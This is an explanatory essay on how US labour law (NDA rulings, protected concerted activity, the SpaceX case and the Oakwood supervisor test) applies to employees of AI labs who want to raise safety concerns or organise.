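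Encode's guide for AI staff cites *McLaren Macomb* as an example of the limits on NDAs and warns that the ruling does not give employees blanket permission to ignore them. The guide does not mention that supervisors are excluded, so team leads could conclude that the ruling covers them.

Companies often try to keep broad wording lawful by adding a savings clause, which states that nothing in the agreement limits certain legal rights. Abruzzo thought such a clause could clarify a vague term but would not necessarily cure an overbroad one, because an employee who reads a sweeping ban and then a general disclaimer may not know which applies. A savings clause is more useful if it names specific rights, such as the right to file a charge with the Board or discuss pay with a reporter.

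Some savings clauses preserve Section 7 rights only for "non-supervisory employees". That wording matches the Act's coverage, but employees must work out for themselves whether they are supervisors under a technical legal test. In a flat organisation, a researcher who coordinates a project may wrongly conclude that the clause excludes her. She could argue under *Stericycle* that the wording is ambiguous and that the Board should read it against the lab, which wrote it. A team lead who is legally a supervisor cannot make this argument, and the rest of the agreement binds him as written unless another law gives him an exception.

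### Employers' objections

Employers object that nobody has to sign a severance agreement, which pays people for something the company values. Bandini, in *Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to the Respondent's Exceptions*, filed in Mammen's case, argues that such agreements serve the public by settling disputes privately. In *McLaren Macomb*, the Board replies that the rights at stake do not belong only to the person signing. When she gives up the right to speak, her former colleagues lose someone who could support them, and the Board loses a witness. The Board depends on witnesses because it cannot open cases itself. The ruling still lets employers settle disputes by paying departing employees to give up their existing legal claims.

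Kaplan also objected that ordinary employees do not read every document with their labour rights in mind. He argued that staff at a company that had never interfered with those rights would have no reason to expect it to use a general clause against them. The majority answered that a threatening clause can deter people even if the employer has a clean record. OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity, which it says it never carried out, supports the majority on this point.

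The objection to *Stericycle* is that employers cannot tell in advance which rules will pass. The Board admitted that its test would not make every outcome predictable, but it thought *Boeing* had achieved predictability by approving rules without looking closely at their wording. AI labs have an unusually good reason to want clear rules, because they cannot undo a leak of model weights. But a rule that names weights and code is clearer to staff than a ban on sharing "internal information", and it would probably pass either test.

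### The Board's direction in late 2026

The Board now has a Republican majority, and its General Counsel wants both rulings overturned. *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026), her memorandum GC 26-04 of 26 August, lists the precedents she is challenging. She has asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in Mammen's case and *Stericycle* in a case against Honeywell. Her regional offices are to keep applying existing law in the meantime.

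Carey does not want to give employers complete freedom over exit terms. According to Bandini's brief, which sets out her position, a clause should be unlawful if it explicitly waives Section 7 rights and the employer has not tailored it narrowly. If the Board rejects that standard, she wants it to return to *Baylor* and *IGT*. The choice would matter to a researcher whose lab offered her extra pay for the broad promise above and had broken no other labour law:

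| Test | When an exit clause is unlawful | The lab's broad clause |
|---|---|---|
| *McLaren Macomb* | Its wording tends to discourage Section 7 activity, and the employer has not tailored it narrowly | Unlawful |
| Carey's proposal | It explicitly waives Section 7 rights, and the employer has not tailored it narrowly | Probably lawful |
| *Baylor* and *IGT* | The offer is not voluntary, affects benefits already earned, or comes in coercive circumstances | Lawful |

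Mammen would win in part even under Carey's proposal. Her employer's secrecy clause would be lawful, but its non-disparagement clause would not, because in Bandini's reading it barred her from helping others in cases before the Board. A lab that threatened employees' vested equity, as OpenAI did until 2024, might lose even under the 2020 test, which assumed that the agreement did not affect benefits employees had already earned.

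The law firm Benesch's summary of the memorandum reported that a third Republican member had been confirmed. The confirmation makes reversal much easier, because by long practice the Board overturns precedent only with three votes. Employers' lawyers disagree about how fast the Board will move. Labor Relations Update's *On the Chopping Block* (2026) took Carey's decision not to make regional offices send cases on these issues to Washington as a sign that she wanted to act quickly. Jackson Lewis thought the same decision might cause delay, because her office could have more trouble finding suitable cases.

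Both rulings still stood at the end of September 2026. The Board's first significant change of precedent after the memorandum came on 23 September in *Lion Elastomers*, according to National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026). That decision makes it easier for employers to discipline employees for misconduct during otherwise protected activity, if the employer shows it would have imposed the same discipline anyway. A researcher who makes a protected complaint abusively could therefore face a greater risk of discipline.

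*Stericycle* may also be vulnerable in the courts. On 2 September a federal appeals court in New York rejected the Board's standard for dress codes that restrict union badges, according to National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for August 2026* (2026). The court objected that the Board presumed even partial restrictions unlawful and required employers to tailor them narrowly, instead of balancing both sides' interests. *Stericycle* uses a similar presumption and tailoring requirement, although the court was not ruling on confidentiality policies.

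The General Counsel can weaken a precedent by bringing fewer cases, even while the precedent remains in force. Early in 2026 Carey's office told its staff to concentrate on workplace rules that are plainly unlawful, such as outright bans on discussing wages, according to Morgan Lewis' *NLRB General Counsel Issues Updated Case Handling Guidance* (2026). Under that approach, the office is unlikely to prosecute a lab over a vague confidentiality policy, even if the policy would fail the *Stericycle* test. An employee can appeal a refusal to prosecute only to the General Counsel's own office, so the enforcement policy may matter more to her than the precedent.

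Many employers require staff to resolve disputes through arbitration, which is private. In *Ralphs Grocery*, decided on 10 August 2026, the Board held that a company may require employees to keep the content and outcome of an arbitration confidential but may not forbid them to reveal that it is taking place. A researcher in arbitration with her lab over cancelled equity could therefore tell colleagues about the dispute, which would alert them to ask a lawyer about their own equity, but the lab could stop her from telling them who won. The Board also upheld the company's savings clause because it was prominent and expressly preserved the right to file charges with the Board. Other labs could use that clause as a model, but a general disclaimer at the back of a long agreement would not meet the same standard.

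As long as the two rulings stand, the researcher can challenge both her lab's exit agreement and its confidentiality policy before the Board. The team lead can do so only if he is not a statutory supervisor or managerial employee, and the self-employed contractor cannot.

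## Safety warnings as concerted activity: from Jefferson Standard to the SpaceX letter

The rulings on exit agreements and workplace rules help an employee only when Section 7 covers what she wants to say. It plainly covers complaints about pay and hours, but often doesn't cover a warning about a dangerous product. The Board and the courts have set the limits in cases involving television programmes, nursing homes and sandwich shops.

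### Acting together, for the employees' own benefit

Section 7 protects an employee's act only if it is concerted and also serves "mutual aid or protection".

The Board's definition of "concerted" comes from the case of Kenneth Prill, a driver whom Meyers Industries fired after he refused to drive a truck with faulty brakes and asked state officials to inspect it. In 1986 the Board held that the NLRA did not protect him because he had acted alone and for himself. Under this definition, an employee acts in concert when she acts with colleagues or on their authority, or when she tries to start or prepare group action. A researcher who emails a regulator without involving anyone else is in Prill's position, however serious the danger. She could meet the definition by writing the email with one colleague.

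It is harder to show that a safety warning serves mutual aid or protection, meaning that it aims to improve employees' own working lives. Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity* describes a simple example of action that does, a walkout over an unheated machine shop. The workers had no union, and the Supreme Court agreed with the Board in 1962 that their employer had broken the law by firing them.

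Both conditions may become stricter. Carey's August memorandum lists protected concerted activity among the areas of law she may challenge, according to National Law Review.

### Appeals to outsiders

Employees do not have to take their complaints to their employer. In 1974 union members at a paper-products factory in Silsbee, Texas, asked to hand out a newsletter on the premises. One part urged workers to write asking their legislators to keep a law against compulsory union membership out of the state constitution. Another attacked the President's veto of a rise in the minimum wage from $1.60 to $2.00 an hour, though the factory's workers already earned more than that. The company refused because it saw no connection between these topics and its dealings with the union.

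In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the workers and held that Section 7 still protects employees when they try to improve their lot through agencies, courts or legislators. It also protects them when they support another company's employees, so Anthropic's staff could sign a public letter about how OpenAI treats its researchers. In 2023 the Board restored protection for employees who speak up for independent contractors and interns, according to the human-resources association SHRM.

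The Court cited earlier cases, including the Ninth Circuit's *Kaiser Engineers v. National Labor Relations Board* (1976). Engineers at the company had written to members of Congress to oppose easier entry for foreign engineers. The appeals court accepted that this was mutual aid because the policy could affect the job security of the engineers who wrote.

The Court also said in *Eastex* that the link to employees' interests can become "so attenuated" that Section 7 no longer applies, and it left the Board to decide case by case when that happens. It did not decide whether the protected parts of a document can also protect the rest. The judge who first heard the case thought they could, but the appeals court disagreed. Lab staff who add a page about public danger to a letter about their workload therefore cannot count on the workload complaint to protect the whole letter.

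### Attacks on the employer's product

Employees in a labour dispute can lose legal protection by attacking what their company sells. Technicians at a broadcaster in Charlotte, North Carolina, began picketing when contract talks reached an impasse. After six weeks they also handed out leaflets signed "WBT Technicians". They complained that the station showed only filmed programmes, some up to five years old, because it lacked the equipment to cover local events, and asked whether the company considered Charlotte a second-class community. The leaflets did not mention the labour dispute, as VanHofwegen notes in *National Labor Relations Board v. Local 1229, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers*, and the company fired ten technicians.

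The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company in *National Labor Relations Board v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard*. The Court regarded the leaflets as a disloyal attack on the product with no visible connection to the contract dispute. Its reasoning did not depend on the leaflets being false. A researcher who posts that her lab's model is unsafe, without mentioning a workplace problem, therefore risks being lawfully fired even if she is right.

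Naming the workplace problem would improve her chances, but she could still lose. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), workers campaigning for paid sick leave at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minneapolis put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. The posters explained the demand for sick leave, but a federal appeals court held that the owner could lawfully fire the organisers because their attack on the safety of its food was so damaging.

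### The nursing home and the hospital

The closest precedent for a call to a regulator about danger to others comes from a nursing home near Buffalo, New York. Its older wing had no central air conditioning, and by the afternoon of July 4, 2002, four residents had gone to hospital. Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant, felt unwell, but her supervisor told her that nobody could leave. The staff's bottled water was locked in an office. Carol Gunnersen, a nurse, called the state health department's Patient Care Hotline and gave Reed the phone. Reed pretended to be a resident's relative and said that several residents were dehydrated, that staff had no water and that she was very hot. The home suspended both women and then fired Reed.

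They lost 3–2 before the National Labor Relations Board in *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc* (2004). The majority accepted that they had acted in concert but held that they had done so for the residents, not themselves. It cited the hotline's name, Reed's pretence and both women's testimony about why they called. It commended them for calling and suggested that state whistleblower law might help them.

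The decision can be criticized on its own facts, because Reed did complain about the heat and the lack of water for staff. The dissenters argued that in a nursing home, concern for patients necessarily involves working conditions. The majority answered that this reasoning would protect any joint action about patient care. Ronald Meisburg, who agreed with the majority, added an argument that could hurt AI staff more. He wrote that the NLRA "is not a general whistleblowers' statute" and compared patients' well-being to a factory's product. Workers may care deeply about the product, but that does not make it one of their working conditions.

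Nurses at Misericordia Hospital in New York had won a similar case in 1979. They had criticised the hospital in a report to an accreditation body, and a federal appeals court upheld the Board's decision in their favour. The majority in *Orchard Park* distinguished that case because the nurses had complained about staffing levels and the number of patients in their care, which affected their own work. It also distinguished a case about an ambulance crew who lacked equipment that the state required, because the shortage interfered with their work and exposed them to lawsuits. The majority suggested that Reed might have won if she had complained that her own thirst left her unable to care for patients.

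This gives lab staff a reason to explain how a danger affects their jobs, but careful wording will not protect a complaint unrelated to their work. The majority said it had looked at the objective facts as well as at what the two women said about their motives.

### Four statements from a lab

Suppose several researchers at a lab publish the following statements under their own names. None of the statements reveals a trade secret.

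| Statement | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Four of us test every new model. We had nine days for the last one and could not finish. We need more people." | *Misericordia* | Protected |
| "The company cut two colleagues' bonuses after they questioned a launch. It must stop punishing dissent." | *Eastex* | Protected |
| "AI agents will soon do most of our research. We want a say in whose jobs disappear." | *Kaiser Engineers* | Probably protected |
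| "The new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The government should block its release." | *Orchard Park* | Probably unprotected |

The statement about staffing is strong because it concerns the researchers' hours and workload. The lab might call it an attack on the product, since the researchers also tell the public that the lab released a model without finishing its tests. But they connect the unfinished tests to their own working conditions, which the technicians in Charlotte failed to do. Their position would be weaker if they spent most of the statement on the model's faults.

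The complaint about bonuses also fits Section 7 well, because pay and discipline are working conditions. Section 7 may protect it even if the NLRA did not protect the colleagues' original objections to the launch, because employees can protest together about how their employer punishes people, whatever the punishment was for.

The researchers who object to automation are defending their jobs, as the engineers in *Kaiser Engineers* were. They could take the same complaint to Congress. Their case is weaker if they mainly argue that automated research could escape human control and mention their jobs only in passing, because the lab could then call their concern about jobs a pretext.

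The warning about a biological weapon is the weakest of the four because the researchers would benefit from a safer model in the same way as everyone else. On Meisburg's reasoning, the model's safety is a quality of the product. The researchers are also asking the government to stop the lab from selling that product, which the lab could call disloyal under *Jefferson Standard*.

Gaskins (2026), in *Sustainability Meets Solidarity*, argues that Section 7 can protect employees who campaign about climate change if they frame it as a workplace issue. That argument might help AI lab employees too. But a roofer working in extreme heat is in danger because of the job, while a researcher is in no more danger from someone else's biological weapon than her neighbours are. She would have a better argument if she could truthfully say that her team lacked the tools to test for biological risks and would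 be blamed for a disaster, because that complaint would resemble the ambulance crew's.

### The SpaceX letter

Engineers at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, tested these rights in June 2022 with an open letter to management. They called Musk "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment", according to Engadget's *The NLRB just gave up on SpaceX workers*. They also described his social media posts as sexual harassment. The next day SpaceX fired four employees it had identified as authors, as Santiago (2026) reports in *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration*. Over the following weeks it questioned others and fired four more who admitted helping.

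The SpaceX letter had a stronger claim to protection than a warning about a rocket would have had, because the engineers acted together and were complaining about harassment at work. SpaceX could have argued that their personal criticism of Musk was disloyal, but the Board never ruled on either argument.

The eight filed charges in November 2022, and on 3 January 2024 the General Counsel's office issued a complaint, a formal accusation against the employer. SpaceX sued the Board the next day, claiming that the Board's structure was unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, paused the hearing. In August 2025 it upheld an order blocking the Board's case because SpaceX was likely to show that the law gave Board members and the agency's judges too much protection from removal by the President.

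SpaceX also argued that it fell under the Railway Labor Act, a separate law for railways and airlines. Abruzzo rejected that argument, but after President Trump fired her, the new leadership of her office agreed to consult the National Mediation Board, which administers that law. The mediation board sided with SpaceX in January 2026. The labour board therefore dismissed the engineers' case on 9 February, according to National Law Review's *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX, Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle* (2026). The dismissal left the constitutional question unresolved, and Amazon and other companies are pursuing similar challenges.

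The engineers had waited more than three years to learn that the agency would not hear their case. They are also suing SpaceX under California law, and the company tried to move that lawsuit into private arbitration. On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the case could stay in court, because a 2021 federal law lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid arbitration. Santiago notes that the ruling also covers the engineers' claims of retaliation for opposing the alleged harassment. A lab employee who had signed an arbitration agreement and was fired over a safety warning alone could not use that exception.

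### Whether the Railway Labor Act reaches xAI

SpaceX's victory matters for AI because Musk announced on 2 February 2026 that the company would merge with xAI, the lab that makes the chatbot Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the combined value at $1.25 trillion. The Railway Labor Act gives workers no equivalent to the NLRA's protection for collective action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026). If that Act covers xAI's staff, they also lose the protections of *McLaren Macomb* and *Stericycle*. In December 2025, the labour board had already dropped a separate case about confidentiality and other terms in SpaceX's severance and arbitration agreements.

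The National Mediation Board's *53 NMB No. 8* (2026) gives two reasons for placing SpaceX under the Railway Labor Act. First, the company offers transport to the public, and its rockets pass through the same airspace as airliners. Second, it carries letters to astronauts under contract with NASA, which the board counted as carrying mail for the government.

The National Mediation Board's opinion probably does not settle whether the Act covers xAI's staff. It came out nineteen days before Musk announced the merger, and its conclusion covers SpaceX and its "employees involved in space transportation operations". In a footnote, the Board discusses a 1963 federal appeals court ruling that the Act did not cover Pan American World Airways employees who maintained a nuclear research station, because their work had nothing to do with air transport. The eight engineers had not claimed that their work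 was unrelated to SpaceX's flights.

An employee who trains or tests Grok could make that claim. SpaceX could answer that the Act's text covers anyone who performs "any work as an employee" of an air carrier, and that its AI systems support its rockets. The employee seems to have the better argument if she works on a general chatbot, but no public ruling has addressed it. She would also have to persuade the General Counsel's office, which joined SpaceX in asking for the mediation board's opinion.

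State law may protect employees when the NLRA does not. A former xAI engineer sued in California in June 2026, claiming the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. If he raised those concerns alone, as Prill did, the NLRA might not have protected him even without the merger.

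### Proposals for AI staff to organise

Technology workers have often organised over what their companies build. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, point to petitions at Google against Project Maven, a military AI programme, and to the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents a minority of staff and cannot negotiate a collective agreement. They interviewed 44 American organisers from 28 workplaces and describe an industry culture that encourages people to see success as a personal achievement, which makes organising harder. They spoke only to people who were already organising, so their study is weak evidence of how many others would join.

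In November 2026, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that AI lab employees should organise. A group called the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff already helps interested employees. Alexander thinks employees don't need a recognised union, because Section 7 protects as few as two people acting together. He argues that many safety demands are also workplace demands, including those about whistleblower protection, outside audits and the size of safety teams. He recommends organising first around the automation of research jobs, an issue that might also attract colleagues who don't worry about AI safety.

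Alexander accepts that a general catastrophe probably doesn't count as a workplace issue, because in his account a disaster would have to damage working conditions more than everything else. *Eastex* does not contain that exact test, since a higher minimum wage also affects workers everywhere, but *Orchard Park* supports the same result. Alexander thinks employees could strike over public danger anyway, because top researchers are scarce and valuable enough that a lab would hesitate to fire a dozen of them. That protects famous researchers more than junior testers, and OpenAI did dismiss three safety researchers in October.

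Striking is riskier than signing a letter. Alexander notes that a lab may hire permanent replacements for employees who strike over their working conditions. Employees who strike to make the government act have even less security. In a footnote to *Eastex*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a scholar who wrote that, when the employer does not control the issue, the argument for denying protection is more convincing for economic pressure than for speech.

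Alexander's most ambitious idea is that staff at rival labs could agree not to build a dangerous system. If OpenAI's leaders wanted a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, its researchers could refuse to work on it and ask their counterparts at Anthropic to do the same. He argues that agreements between unions get less scrutiny under competition law than agreements between companies, but admits that this example may be only borderline legal. The main danger is that the labs' executives might be using their staff to make a deal that the executives could not lawfully make themselves. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a union loses its exemption from competition law when it joins employers in shutting out their competitors.

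He also suggests that employees who dislike the word "union" could call their group a research council. The name would make no legal difference. The NLRA forbids employers to dominate or fund a labour organisation, so even a lab whose leaders welcomed the council could not set it up or pay for it.

The most serious gap in Alexander's proposal is that it does not discuss the exclusion of supervisors and managers. The proposal depends on senior researchers whom a lab cannot easily replace, but they are also the most likely to direct colleagues or set policy. If a new group had only two members and both were statutory supervisors, the lab could generally fire them for joining it.

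A researcher is probably protected if she and a colleague complain publicly that their team is too small to test a model properly, but not if they warn only that the model endangers the public. Their team lead has the same rights only if he is neither a statutory supervisor nor a managerial employee. A self-employed contractor has no such rights, although the researcher may campaign on his behalf.

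## Supervisors: the Oakwood Healthcare test applied to technical leads

A lab that dismisses a team lead for signing a joint complaint can defend itself by proving that he is a statutory supervisor. The definition of a supervisor grew out of a dispute over factory foremen. In 1947 the Supreme Court held that the NLRA gave foremen the same right to organise as the people they oversaw, and Congress took that right away later that year. According to *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2006), the NLRB's leading decision on who counts as a supervisor, the Senate committee thought employers needed the undivided loyalty of their foremen. But it meant to keep protecting "straw bosses" and "lead men", who led a small crew while doing the same work as everyone else.

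Many team leads at AI labs resemble the lead men because they write code and run experiments alongside their colleagues. Whether the Act treats them the same way depends on their powers.

### The twelve powers

Section 2(11) of the NLRA lists twelve kinds of authority over other employees:

- hiring, promoting, transferring, suspending, laying off, recalling or discharging them;
- assigning, rewarding or disciplining them;
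- "responsibly" directing them;
- adjusting, or settling, their grievances.

Authority to take any one of the twelve actions is enough to make someone a supervisor if the person holds it in the employer's interest and if using it takes independent judgment rather than being routine or clerical. Authority to effectively recommend one of these actions also counts. A lead who could discipline a colleague but never has may still be a supervisor, because the definition requires having the authority, not using it.

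Whoever claims that a person is a supervisor must prove it, a rule the Supreme Court unanimously approved in *NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care* (2001). If a lab fires a team lead over a letter and argues that, as a supervisor, he had no right to sign it, the lab must show that he probably held one of the twelve powers. The General Counsel bears the same burden if she argues that the lab is responsible for the lead's threat to a colleague because he was a supervisor.

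### Why expert judgment counts

*Kentucky River* concerned six registered nurses at a care home in Pippa Passes, Kentucky. A union wanted to represent the home's staff of about 110, including the nurses. The home objected that the nurses were supervisors because they directed less-skilled colleagues.

The Board replied that the nurses did not use independent judgment. It argued in the Justice Department's petition that brought the case to the Supreme Court, *NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care, Inc*, that "independent judgment" excluded "ordinary professional or technical judgment" used to direct less-skilled employees according to the employer's standards. The Board had a practical reason for this reading, since the NLRA expressly covers professional employees and many of them have an assistant to direct.

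The Court rejected the Board's reading by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that the Board could decide how much discretion a supervisor needs. But he objected that the Board had excluded all judgment that drew on professional training, even in important decisions that the employer barely constrained. He also objected that the Board made this exception for only one of the twelve supervisory powers, responsible direction. Decisions about hiring and promotion also draw on professional knowledge, and he could find no case in which the Board had held that this made the judgment less independent.

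The ruling bars what might have been the team lead's best argument, that his decisions about colleagues don't count toward supervisor status because they are technical judgments about machine learning. He can still argue that he has too little discretion, or that his decisions concern the research rather than the people doing it.

### What the Board decided in Oakwood

In a three-to-two decision five years later, the Board used a dispute at a hospital in Taylor, Michigan, to define three vague terms in Section 2(11). Many of the hospital's roughly 181 staff nurses served as charge nurses, who oversaw a unit during a shift for an extra $1.50 an hour. The hospital wanted to exclude the charge nurses from a union election.

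The majority held that to "assign" an employee means to give her a place of work, a time of work or significant overall duties. A charge nurse assigns a colleague by making her responsible for giving a group of patients their medication, but not by telling her to give one patient a sedative now, because that is an instruction about a single task.

"Responsibly to direct" also covers those single tasks, but it requires accountability. The employer must have given the person authority to direct and correct the work, and the person must face a real prospect of adverse consequences for failing to do so. The majority thought this requirement separated people who take management's side from people who just want a job finished. Someone who will suffer for a colleague's mistakes has different interests from that colleague and may have to override the colleague's wishes.

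Under the majority's definition of "independent judgment", a person must weigh information and reach a decision free of other people's control, and the decision must be more than routine. A nurse who staffs a shift using a fixed nurse-to-patient ratio does not meet this standard, because the ratio determines how many nurses she needs. Neither does a nurse who assigns the only colleague fluent in sign language to a patient who needs it, because the choice is obvious. But a nurse who compares her patients' conditions with her colleagues' skills to decide assignments is using independent judgment.

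People who supervise only part of the time count as supervisors if they spend a "regular and substantial" share of their working time on it. "Regular" means according to a pattern or schedule. The Board has never set a minimum for "substantial", but it has found 10% to 15% to be enough.

The hospital failed to prove that any charge nurse responsibly directed others. It had once disciplined a charge nurse for handing out work unfairly, but this showed only that she was accountable for her own performance, not her colleagues'. The hospital had stronger evidence on assignment, with witnesses describing charge nurses who gave dialysis patients to a colleague skilled in dialysis and avoided giving other seriously ill patients to a nurse who was monitoring a blood transfusion.

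The Board therefore held that twelve permanent charge nurses, who did the job on every shift they worked, were supervisors, but that 112 others who took turns at it were not, because the hospital had shown no regular pattern to their turns. (Project leadership also rotates at some AI labs as projects end.) The emergency-room charge nurses kept their protection because they did not use independent judgment when they assigned colleagues to areas of the department. They made those assignments without considering anyone's skills or how ill the patients were.

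The case arose from an election, but the same definitions matter when an employer dismisses someone. *Guideline Memorandum Concerning Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (Meisburg, 2007) explains to the Board's regional offices how to apply them in cases about unfair labour practices, the NLRA's term for violations by employers and unions. Meisburg, a former Board member, was by then General Counsel.

### Lead workers and repair crews

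*Croft Metals, Inc* (2006), which the NLRB decided on the same day as *Oakwood*, concerned 25 to 35 "lead persons" among about 350 production and maintenance workers at a Mississippi factory that made doors and windows. The company had given leads written warnings when their crews missed targets or stood idle, so they were accountable for their crews' work and responsibly directed others. They were still not supervisors, because their direction was routine. The leads who loaded trucks, for example, followed a delivery schedule and a standard loading pattern, and one described his instructions as "where to put it and how to put it".

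According to their job descriptions, the leads directed everyone in their area and made use of each employee's capabilities. The descriptions did not help the company because it offered almost no evidence of what the leads considered when they made decisions. A lab would likewise need examples of actual decisions, not just a job advertisement or an internal page describing what its leads do.

A third decision that day, *Golden Crest*, concerned charge nurses who could ask nursing assistants to do things but mostly could not require them to. According to the law firm Littler's summary, *NLRB clarifies and expands key aspects supervisory status test*, the Board did not treat these requests as assignments. The employer also rated the nurses on how well they directed others. According to HR Daily Advisor, that did not make them accountable, because the employer could not show that a poor rating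 would have any consequences for a nurse.

Decisions about repair shops are also useful comparisons for engineering teams, because skilled people there divide up technical problems. In a D.C. Circuit case (2018), a man named Deming gave out repair work to truck mechanics according to their "known skill or experience". The court held that this did not make him a supervisor. The fleet manager had already told him which repairs the trucks needed, and Deming was not accountable for how the mechanics did them.

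Deming kept his protection although he matched work to skills, as the permanent charge nurses who lost theirs did. The difference seems to be how much each had to weigh. Sending a brake repair to the mechanic known for brakes takes little thought once someone else has decided the brakes need repair. The nurses had to compare several patients' needs with several colleagues' abilities, estimate how long the care would take and adjust everyone's workload.

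### Five duties of a team lead

Suppose four colleagues work on the team lead's project, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, and a research director is in charge of all five. The lead sets research tasks, reviews code, interviews job candidates, writes performance reviews and recommends pay.

Assigning research tasks can make a technical lead a supervisor even if he has no other power. If he decides that one colleague will spend the next three months on cyberattack tests and another on biological risks, he is giving them significant overall duties. If he chooses by comparing their expertise, their workloads and the difficulty of each problem, he is using independent judgment, much as the twelve nurses in Oakwood Healthcare did. The lab would not have to prove that he is accountable for their results, because the test requires accountability for responsible direction but not for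 assignment.

The analysis of the same duty changes if the director chooses the tests and the lead only passes each one to the obvious specialist, as Deming did. It also changes if the lead proposes projects that his colleagues are free to decline, because a request is not an assignment. If he asks a colleague to rerun one failed test, that single task could count as direction but not as assignment.

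Reviewing code does not usually make a technical lead a supervisor. When the lead finds an error and refuses to approve a change until his colleague fixes it, he is judging the code. His colleagues probably review his code in the same way, and that does not make them his supervisors. The lab would have to show that he directs their work, can make them correct it and is likely to be penalized if they don't. Blaming him for approving a faulty change would not be enough, since approving it was his own work. The lab's case would be much stronger if it had given him the authority to correct his colleagues' poor code and had cut his bonus because they kept writing it.

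Interviewing candidates takes plenty of judgment, so a lead's status as a supervisor depends on whether the lead's hiring recommendations are effective. A recommendation is effective if the employer normally follows it without making its own inquiry. If the employer does inquire, the recommendation isn't effective, even when the employer ends up agreeing with it. At the door and window factory, the personnel director gave a lead's suggestion more weight than another worker's, but he still interviewed the candidate himself, so the lead's suggestion was not an effective recommendation.

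A lead who is one of six interviewers and whose score goes to a hiring committee is only giving input. He is probably a supervisor if the director hires the people he picks without meeting them. This duty alone can make him a supervisor. In a decision soon after *Croft Metals*, the NLRB found that two men at a truck-maintenance site in Oregon were supervisors and relied only on their effective recommendations about hiring.

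Evaluating people is not one of the twelve powers, so performance reviews count only if they lead to something that is, such as a reward or promotion. Some leads at the factory completed yearly evaluations, but the company did not use them to decide raises, promotions or awards. Many technology companies do use ratings for those decisions. If a lead's rating directly affects a colleague's bonus, he is in effect rewarding her. If a group of managers compares ratings across teams, reads the evidence and often changes the result, his review is one of several things they consider.

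Recommending pay is the clearest sign of supervision, since rewarding employees is on the list. If the lead proposes a larger equity grant for a colleague, he is probably a supervisor if the director routinely approves his proposals. He probably isn't if the director only asks him how the colleague is doing, then sets the grant herself after consulting others and checking the lab's pay bands.

The lab needs to prove only one of these powers. Even if its arguments about code, hiring, reviews and pay fail, the lead would still count as a supervisor if its argument about research tasks succeeds. He also has to judge whether he is a supervisor before he signs anything, when he may not know how much weight the director gives his advice. It would help him to know who else has a say in hiring and pay, and whether his colleagues can turn down the work he suggests.

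### Does the test exclude too many professionals?

Wilma Liebman and Dennis Walsh, the dissenters in *Oakwood*, warned that the decision could create a class of workers with neither the powers of management nor the rights of employees. They thought this class might include most professionals, and cited a projection that there would be almost 34 million professionals by 2012, or 23.3% of the workforce. They quoted a judge's remark that most professionals direct somebody, as a lawyer directs a secretary and a doctor directs nurses.

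Liebman and Walsh also relied on the wording of Section 2(11), which refers to assigning employees, whereas people ordinarily speak of assigning tasks. They would therefore have limited "assign" to decisions about someone's job classification, workplace or hours. For "responsibly to direct", they would have asked whether a person was in charge of a work unit, as a foreman was. The hospital's charge nurses did not decide staffing or budgets. They usually gave out the work in the half hour before a shift changed, and spent most of their day on ordinary nursing. They worked under several layers of undisputed supervisors.

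A lab's team lead would have a much stronger claim to legal protection under the dissenters' reading. Deciding who studies which risk would no longer count as assignment, and the lab would have to show that the lead ran a unit or held one of the other supervisory powers.

The majority replied that a professional does not become a supervisor by using professional judgment. A nurse who decides that a patient needs close monitoring is still an employee, unless she assigns someone to do it or responsibly directs them. The majority also thought the accountability requirement would keep the exclusion narrow, and said anyone who disliked the results should ask Congress to change the statute. The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Much ado about nothing*, a 2007 defence of the decision, argues that the unions' real defeat had come earlier, in *Kentucky River*.

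Later cases give the majority some support. The Sixth Circuit, which had ruled against the Board in *Kentucky River*, agreed with it in 2012 that another employer's charge nurses were not supervisors. Justia's *Frenchtown Acquisition Co. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* (2012) reports that the employer tried to prove that the nurses had authority to assign, direct, discipline, hire and transfer, and failed on every point. Also, the figure of 34 million was a count of all professionals, not an estimate of how many would lose their rights.

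These cases are less reassuring for leads at AI labs than for those in nursing homes and factories. The factory's leads kept their protection because their decisions were routine, and research leads make few routine decisions. The twelve nurses lost their rights for doing what a research lead does when matching unusual problems to specialists. The dissenters also feared that employers would make people accountable for minor tasks in order to exclude them from protection. *Golden Crest* makes that harder by requiring that the accountability have real consequences, but a lab could still introduce such consequences.

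In response, Congress considered the RESPECT Act, which would have removed assignment and responsible direction from the list and required a supervisor to spend most of his working time using the remaining powers. The bill did not become law. Courts could still change the test, because they no longer defer to the Board's reading of the National Labor Relations Act. A lab or a dismissed lead could therefore ask an appeals court for a different test.

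### What a supervisor keeps

The NLRA gives supervisors almost no protection when they join their colleagues' complaints. The leading case began in April 1980 at a Chevrolet dealership, where Terry Doss led a crew of salesmen. At a union meeting, Doss said he thought the union would find it hard to represent the salesmen. When the dealership fired some of them, he asked a manager why it was dismissing one of its best men. He then asked a second manager and kept pressing for an answer, and that manager fired him.

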